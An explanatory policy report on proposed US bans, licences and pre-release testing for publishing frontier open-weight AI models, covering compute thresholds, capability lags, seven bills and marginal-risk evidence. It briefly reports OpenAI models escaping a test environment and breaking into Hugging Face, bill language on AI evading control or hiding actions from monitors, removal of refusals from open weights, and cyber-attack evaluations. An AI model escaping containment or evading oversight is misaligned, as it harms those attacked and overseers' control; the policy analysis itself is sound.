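# National bans and licensing for publishing frontier AI models, and the problem of acting alone

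## What does it mean to publish a frontier AI model, and who does it?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep their most capable models on their own servers and sell access to them. Other developers publish theirs by putting the model itself on a public website, where anyone can download, run and alter it. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards, so some lawmakers and researchers have proposed that governments ban publication of the most capable models, or allow it only with a licence or after a test. But strong published models come from China, the United States and Europe, so if a country restricts only its own developers, people there may download a foreign model instead. Whether a restriction makes sense therefore depends partly on what other governments do, and governments differ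 in what they mean by control.

### Weights, parameters and compute

A language model is a very long calculation. It turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them together with billions of fixed numbers, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment (a "token") that might come next. The fixed numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. The terms are nearly synonymous, but people tend to say "parameters" when they count them and "weights" when they talk about the files. They start out random, and during training the developer's computers adjust them after each batch of text to improve the predictions. The program that runs the finished calculation is short by comparison, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters,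 as TechInformed reported. At one byte each, that is about 2.8 terabytes, too much for a laptop but not for a company that rents servers.

The usual measure of a training run is its compute: the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications, that went into it. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in use and D the number of tokens in the training text. Take a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 from July 2025. It has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them on any one token, and Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of models, estimates its training compute at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by 6 × 22 billion gives about 36 trillion tokens of text.

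Training compute is only a rough guide to a model's ability. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its estimate for OpenAI's closed GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is about eleven times that. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The original GPT-4, from 2023, took more than three times the compute of Kimi K2.5 and scores 126. A law that covers only models above a FLOP threshold could therefore miss a model that is more capable than some it covers.

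### Closed, open-weight and open source

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) arranges models along a spectrum. Closed models are at one end, where users send queries and get answers. Open-source models are at the other, where developers disclose the training data, the training code and the weights. Open-weight models lie in between because their developers publish the weights but not the method that produced them.

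News coverage often treats the last two as the same, but hardly any strong model is open source in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI, which requires a description of what the training data contains and how it was put together. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against that definition and found that none supplied this description. Mozilla does mention a fully open model, a national one that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and code.

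Open weights can also come with conditions. According to TechInformed, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 permits use, modification and redistribution, but some companies that sell access to the model must sign a separate agreement, and large products must carry Moonshot's branding. Such terms are hard to enforce against someone who already has the files. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence prohibited it.

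The difference between open-weight and open-source models matters little for a rule aimed at misuse, because a stranger needs only the weights to use a model. Having the training data and code as well would help a rival rebuild the model.

### What changes when the weights are public

While a model is closed, every request passes through servers that the developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse, run classifiers (programs that flag or block dangerous requests), ban users, fix a safeguard after someone gets around it, or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that publication permanently ends these options. The developer can still run its own hosted copy with every safeguard in place, but it cannot control other copies.

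Before publishing a model, a developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, and the published files include this protection. But the refusals are stored in the weights like everything else the model has learned, and AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often remove them easily. Özcan and colleagues add that users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident when they retrain a model for a harmless purpose, without ordinary tests showing the damage.

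Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the necessary hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the Chinese company's model from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and ran it on CAISI's own cloud servers. It sent no queries to Z.ai's service.

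Others can also build on the model. Developers have made more than 170,000 derivative models from Alibaba's Qwen series, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's autumn survey. Some derivatives are retrained for a new task, and others are only compressed. Nvidia, for example, made a smaller version of GLM-5.2, and Brookings recounts that Hugging Face used it in July 2026 to investigate an intrusion into its own systems. Neither American company needed the agreement of Z.ai, the Chinese company that trained GLM-5.2.

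Developers can release a model as a hosted service before they publish its weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes published a joint test of the model. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai also launched GLM-5.3 as a service first and held back the weights to finish safety work. By mid-October, Epoch was counting it as an open-weight model. A state could use this interval to test a model before publication, if it is content to let the developer sell access meanwhile. But the planned interval for Kimi K3 was only eleven days, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the two institutes to a selection of their cyber tests.

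### Who publishes

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. The leading publishers are Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Z.ai (GLM), and Xiaomi and MiniMax also release large models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer survey, reports that the largest new Chinese open model in each of the first seven months of 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of those months, no original American open model reached 130 billion. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese ones. The Wire China put the Chinese share of models downloaded from Hugging Face at 41 percent, even though China blocks the site.

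American companies published more models in the second half of 2026. Nvidia had already released Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion parameters, and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab had released Inkling, with 952 billion. Amazon (2026) introduced an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December and compared it with Meta's Muse Spark Open, a second Inkling model and Mistral Large 4 from France. Nvidia has announced a Nemotron 4 family and plans the first release for early 2027, according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*. OpenAI and Google also publish models, but smaller ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, and Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, released in April 2026, were far from either company's best.

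The best American models are closed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among that month's flagships, and none of them is available for download. Some Chinese models are closed too, including Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max. On Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, American models took the top ten places in the week of 16 November, and the highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3, came 22nd, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Those votes measure users' preferences, which are only loosely related to what a model can do.

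Frontier models also make up a tiny share of downloads. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those above 100 billion parameters account for 1 percent of all downloads to date, and those below 1 billion for 83 percent. A rule covering only the very largest models would leave nearly all of these downloads unaffected.

### How far behind are the open models?

The lag between closed and open models matters to any publication rule because it is roughly how long a capability stays behind access controls. The usual way to measure it is to match an open model with the closed model that performed about as well, then count the months between their release dates. Estimates range from two to eight months, depending on the test.

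Epoch's four-month figure is the broadest. It is the average lag on the ECI since January 2026 and corresponds to 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. AISI measured only hacking ability, in two ways. On 70 short tasks that each require a specific skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack unaided, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI's headline figure is therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. DeepSeek's model doesn't quite fit that figure, because on the main range it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber ability.

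Newer figures appear in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects the group's findings on the subject, and in the Mozilla and Hugging Face surveys.

| Measured by | What the test covers | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks merged (ECI) | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | CAISI's own set of benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
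| CAISI, July 2026 | CAISI's own set of benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber tasks and ranges | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | Fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | Best available | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks merged | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
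| 凤凰网, December 2026 | A composite leaderboard | Leading open models | 2 to 5 months |

Part of the spread probably arises because public benchmarks overstate how good open models are. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that CAISI wrote. Amazon's figures are similar. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra 77.9 to 71.2 on a public software benchmark, but lost 58.6 to 80.8 on tasks that Amazon had drawn from its own business and kept out of training. Amazon was promoting a competing product, so some caution about its figures is warranted, but CAISI had nothing to sell. The lower figures in the table are best read as minimums.

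It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate of the lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Epoch's October estimate for cyber is longer than AISI's for short tasks, but the two used different tests, so comparing them doesn't show a trend.

A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is at any given moment. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautioned that its four-to-seven-month result did not predict whether open models would repeat them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a partial answer. The two bodies had models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript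 in the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models managed to run code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, on 20 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did so on none. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, however, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps against GLM-5.2's 11, and it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

### Four measures that people call a "ban"

Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote in September 2026 that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". "Ban" could mean any of four measures, which bind different people and have different effects.

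A *publication ban* forbids domestic developers from publishing the weights of any model in a defined class, regardless of how safe the individual model is. Developers may still build such models and sell access to them.

A *publication licence* makes official permission a condition. The developer applies and waits, and until an authority says yes the weights stay private.

*Pre-release testing with a power to block* reverses the default, since the developer must submit the model for evaluation but may then publish it unless the authority objects. In practice, this can differ little from a licence. If the authority has no deadline for finishing its tests, the developer is in effect waiting for permission. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only after credible evidence that its risks are manageable. In law, that could become either a licence or a testing requirement,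 depending on who judges the evidence and what the developer may do in the meantime.

*Barring foreign weights* restricts the companies, public agencies and hosting services that would use models from abroad, but does not restrict domestic publication. Brookings argues against this kind of ban for Chinese open-weight models. A government could bar Chinese weights while subsidising American ones, which is nearly the opposite of a publication ban.

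Voluntary testing is none of these, because a developer can decline it. The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary testing scheme in the United States for high-risk frontier models. As of August, the scheme did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

A country can adopt any of the four measures alone or as part of a bargain. A unilateral restriction is one that a country adopts without a matching commitment from any other. A reciprocal commitment is one that a country makes on condition that another makes a matching one.

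## Which restrictions have been proposed, and what would each forbid?

American lawmakers and companies have proposed several rules that could delay or stop the release of a frontier model. Most concern testing or emergencies, and none of the seven compared here is strictly a publication ban. Some would cover companies that give their models away, while others apply only to companies that sell access.

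### Licences, monitoring and a veto

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for AI legislation that would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models (the senators' example was GPT-4) to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. To hold a licence, a company would have had to test its models before deployment and report harmful incidents.

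In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, reported on open-weight models at President Biden's request. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the publication of model weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence on the risks, and act if the evidence warranted it.

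In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have forbidden developers to release such a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack, and required them to be able to shut their models down. Open-weight developers had objected that nobody can shut down a copy on someone else's computer, and the final text limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because a threshold based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill from the same period, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, chips and rented computing, but it lapsed.

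None of the newer proposals had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and the new Congress meets in January. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, possibly with different wording.

### Testing before release

Hawley introduced another bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for "advanced" AI systems. Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use would have to take part, whatever their revenue, and hand over the system's code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and the bill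 expressly defines deployment to include open-source release. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

However, S. 2938 does not require a model to pass the department's tests, or expressly give the department power to refuse a model that does badly. The department would test for dangers such as loss of control and report the risks it found to the developer. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test. If taking part means only cooperating and supplying what the department requests, a developer could publish while the tests were still running. If taking part means waiting for the results, a slow department could hold up publication indefinitely. The programme is partly a way of gathering evidence for later legislation, and within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The programme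 would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The American AI Security Act comes closer to letting the government test models before release and block them. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before their initial release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. In general, the developer could then deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

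This default protects developers if the agency never answers. It also breaks with President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, whose voluntary framework, MeriTalk notes, expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. "Initial release" would ordinarily include publishing the weights, and for open-weight releases the NSA's recommendations could matter more than the delay. If the NSA recommended safeguards that work only on a hosted model, such as monitoring requests, it would in effect be telling the developer to keep the weights private.

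### Emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, is the most detailed of the bills. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, traces it to a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. That draft's duties for developers largely mirrored recent state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

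The Act would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company that has trained one is a "frontier developer". By the time it releases a new model, it would have to publish a report covering the model's intended uses and the results of any risk assessments. It would also have to report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning of them.

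Larger companies have further duties. A "large" developer has, over the past three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and follow it, register with the Commerce Department, and pay for a yearly independent audit. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a private, government-licensed evaluator to assess whether its precautions are adequate, but it does not need a licence for the model itself.

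The FRONTIER Act covers published weights because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. Releasing the weights of a previously closed model can also count as a substantial modification, which requires a new report.

A separate part of the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or deployment if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe is a single incident in which the model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of several things, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

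The Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a full finding, and without warning if the danger left no time for one. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Violating an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violation up to ten years in prison. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan points out that no other federal power could be used to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This might rule out a repeat of the export directive that restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

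The Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if they can find it outside general-purpose AI models. An American developer therefore could not use this exclusion by showing that a Chinese open-weight model gives the same answers. The developer might have a stronger argument under another clause, which counts help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", but the bill does not settle whether help from a downloadable Chinese model is publicly available.

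The text may change before any vote. Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The July version would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models. The reworked version would override only state laws that are less strict.

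The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a narrower purpose. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would require companies to be able to stop their systems from running, cut off users and shut the systems down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents, including unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage, and a system hiding its actions from those monitoring it.

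A company can ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but must obey it in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused, whereas under the American AI Security Act a lack of response favours the developer. The company can still go to court. Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

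The Kill Switch Act covers a system only if it was developed with more than $100 million worth of computing and the company operates it, earns at least $500 million a year from it, and offers access through a hosted service or something similar. A developer that only publishes weights would probably fall outside this definition. The omission fits the bill's purpose, since Lieu argued for the bill in an August interview by pointing to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Homeland Security could later extend the definitions by rule, and in doing so would have to consider how developers make their weights available.

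Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. It would let the federal government block a model's release or use only with a judge's approval and only if there were an imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Developers would also have to test their most powerful models and submit them to independent evaluation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. One difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary act without a judge's prior approval, and the courts cannot normally review an order until it becomes final. For published weights, even a short wait for a judge could be too long, because people can copy the files as soon as they appear.

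### Slowing development, or forbidding it

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went beyond the company's draft. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, and sets out principles for legislation. The most relevant is mandatory testing of the most advanced models. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that government agencies or licensed private testers would do the testing, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, adds that the government could block models it judged unsafe. Amodei had made a similar proposal in June. The Decoder reported that he wanted an agency able to block or pull dangerous models, and that he compared it to the agency that certifies aircraft. The power to pull a model would be of very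 little use if the model were open-weight.

Amodei's other principles deal mainly with how companies develop models. Companies would assess risks before training or using advanced models internally, and would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. They would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safeguards. To be effective, the waiting period would have to apply to publication too, because anyone who downloaded the model could immediately use it to help build a successor.

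According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. This objection is stronger for open-weight models, because a regulator that approves one by mistake cannot withdraw the model. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the new Democratic majorities could push AI legislation through Congress, although the White House may resist it.

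A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. They announced their plans on 3 September 2026 and, according to Common Dreams, introduced the bill later that month. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes a summary of the bill, whose definition of superintelligent AI covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as systems capable of dominating humans, for example by overthrowing the US government.

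The ban covers deployment, so it would presumably cover publication too, and it would treat open and closed superintelligent models the same way. Its wording leaves a lot open to interpretation. For example, if a model beat most people at mathematics but was poor at other tasks, an official or a court would have to decide whether it matched human performance. The pause would affect developers sooner than the ban. It would continue for as long as the government failed to agree on regulations, which makes this the only one of the seven proposals under which official inaction stops developers from building new models.

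The table summarises the seven proposals.

| Proposal | What it covers | Who decides | If the government does nothing | Penalty | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | "Advanced" AI systems, at any revenue | Energy Department tests, with no express power to refuse | No deadline for finishing tests | At least $1M a day | Covered expressly |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Commerce Secretary | Release goes ahead, and existing orders expire | Up to $1M a day for most violations; up to $10M a day and prison for violating an order | Covered |
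| AI Kill Switch Act | Hosted systems with over $100M of computing and at least $500M in yearly revenue | Homeland Security | Request to reconsider an order counts as refused | Up to $2M a day, or $20M for violating an order | Probably not covered |
| American AI Security Act (MeriTalk) | "Covered foundation models" | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Release may go ahead after the deadline | Not reported | Apparently covered, as a release |
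| Anthropic's draft (The Straits Times) | The most powerful models | Government, with a judge's approval | Release is not blocked | Not reported | Apparently covered, as a release |
| Amodei's outline (InfoCom) | The most advanced models | Government agencies or licensed testers, with a government power to block | Not reported | Not reported | Covered, on his stated view of testing |
| Sanders–Casar bill (WLRN, Common Dreams) | Superintelligence, plus a pause on advanced AI | Congress, through the ban itself | Pause continues | Not reported | Apparently covered, as deployment |

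### A start-up with a three-trillion-parameter model

Suppose a well-funded American start-up with only $10 million in yearly revenue wants to publish a model with 3 trillion parameters, slightly more than Kimi K3 has. It trained the model on 40 trillion tokens of text. Whether the model crosses a compute threshold depends on how many of its parameters it uses for each token.

Suppose it uses 60 billion of them, a small share, as large open-weight models often do. The rule of thumb for training compute then gives

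C ≈ 6 × (6 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is about a seventh of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If the model used all 3 trillion parameters for every token, the result would be fifty times larger, about 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and well above the threshold.

The cost differs just as much. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, the cheaper version needs about 10 million chip-hours, or $25 million, and the more expensive one needs about 500 million, or $1.25 billion. The prices are only illustrative, but moderate changes would still leave the two versions on opposite sides of the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold.

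The FRONTIER Act would not apply to the cheaper version. The start-up would not have to publish a report, and the Commerce Secretary could not issue an emergency order, because both provisions cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, also falls below that threshold. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend the rules to such models as training becomes more efficient.

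In the expensive version, the start-up would be a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act. It would have to publish a report on the model and report serious incidents, and it would be subject to emergency orders. A "large" developer must meet two thresholds, $1 billion in AI spending and $50 million in revenue, and the start-up meets only the first. It would therefore not need a safety framework, an audit or registration.

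The Commerce Secretary could lawfully stop the start-up from publishing the weights, but might not hear about the release in time. The start-up has no duty to warn the department beforehand, and no licensed evaluator is watching it. It may publish its report at the same moment as the weights.

The Kill Switch Act would not cover either version of the model, because the start-up earns far less than $500 million from it. S. 2938 has no revenue test, so the start-up would have to join the testing programme before publishing if the model counts as "advanced". Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have a covered model for up to 60 days, whereas Moonshot planned to hold back Kimi K3's weights for eleven days.

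Anthropic's draft would let the government seek a judge's approval to block the release if the model was powerful enough to be covered and the danger was imminent. Amodei's outline would subject the model to mandatory testing if it counted as one of the most advanced. A test based on capability could also cover the cheaper version. The Sanders–Casar ban would apply only if the model were superintelligent, although the pause might have prevented the start-up from training it.

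Suppose Congress extends the Kill Switch Act to cover the start-up. The start-up publishes the weights, 10,000 people download them, and a month later the government orders a shutdown. The start-up can turn off its own servers, close its customers' accounts and delete the files from its download page, but it can't disable the 10,000 copies that people have already downloaded.

An order under the FRONTIER Act would go a little further. It applies to altered versions of the model as well as the original, and it binds people who knowingly act together with the developer, which might include a website that kept distributing the files on the start-up's behalf. But it would not bind a stranger running a private copy, whom officials may be unable to find anyway. To prevent the use of a dangerous open-weight model, the government therefore has to act before publication.

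### Who wants a publication ban?

The clearest American call for a publication ban came before any of these bills. In early 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI released an action plan, commissioned by the State Department, in which Jérémie Harris, Edouard Harris and Mark Beall urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for violators. The department did not endorse their views. Beall now leads the AI Policy Network, one of the groups that support the AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has also argued against publishing the largest models. But few named people appear to advocate a strict legal ban, and none of the seven proposals adopts Gladstone's idea.

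The July 2026 debate about bans was mostly about whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, which officials were reportedly considering. Many technology companies signed a letter defending open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that stopping American companies from using foreign open-weight models would not prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

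Anthropic's statement treats published weights as potentially more dangerous than closed models. Amodei proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and to stop industrial-scale distillation, in which companies copy American models by training their own on the outputs. He disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute.

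Critics had questioned Anthropic's motives well before July. In November 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to an Anthropic report on AI-assisted hacking by claiming that people were using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. A year later, Bullock made nearly the opposite criticism. He agreed with much of Amodei's November essay but said that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted, its own October draft, did none of the sensible things the essay described. In comments that Common Dreams quotes, he wrote that Anthropic should be judged on its actions and predicted that it would keep opposing strong safety laws.

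Neither criticism shows that Anthropic has asked for a publication ban. LeCun's worry about regulation still has some force, because a testing requirement could have much the same effect as a ban, depending on what a model must do to pass. For example, a model that can help someone make a biological weapon but normally refuses to may pass if testers leave its refusals in place. If they assume that users will remove the refusals, as users of an open-weight model often can, it will fail unless the developer keeps it closed. A rule based on that assumption would allow weaker models to be published but could keep the most capable ones closed until someone learned how to make their safeguards permanent. Amodei thinks research may yet make open-weight models safer, and he wants test results to settle whether the risk is manageable. He also accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective,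 which would require the Chinese government's agreement. He considers limited cooperation against AI-enabled biological weapons possible because China would benefit too.

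## What does the evidence say about the harms and benefits of published weights?

Someone who wants to misuse a published model can already search the web, read textbooks and pay for closed models. The published model's *marginal risk* is the harm it adds beyond what those sources already make possible. If it offers no more help than they do, keeping its weights private would prevent very little harm, even if its answers look alarming on their own.

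### Marginal risk

A group led by researchers at Stanford and Princeton brought the idea of marginal risk into the debate about open models, first in a policy brief that *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises, and then in a longer paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The longer paper sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk. An analyst should identify the threat and who poses it, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the existing defences, show what open models add, work out how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions and uncertainties.

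"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, against its steps for assessing risk and found six of them incomplete. The six weren't necessarily wrong, but none of them showed on its own that open models had increased the danger.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the marginal risk in two cases themselves. They judged it low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models on systems they knew better than attackers did. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made such pictures easy for non-experts to produce, some of the models ran on a phone, and there was no good defence. They made the judgement about security flaws in February 2024 and assumed that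 better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence, an assumption that looks much less safe now.

The result also depends on what the analyst compares the model with. If R(S) is the expected harm when attackers can use a set of tools S, the marginal risk of publishing a model M is

ΔR = R(S with M) − R(S)

When S already includes a foreign open-weight model about as good as M, the marginal risk ΔR is small, even if both models are dangerous. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly more capable than the last. Each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the total added risk may be large. Marginal risk is therefore a better guide to a single release than to a law that would govern all releases.

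The method also is not enough to decide whether to publish a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits and that it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

The best direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology comes from a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly split 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic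 sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks after the fact, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success less likely.

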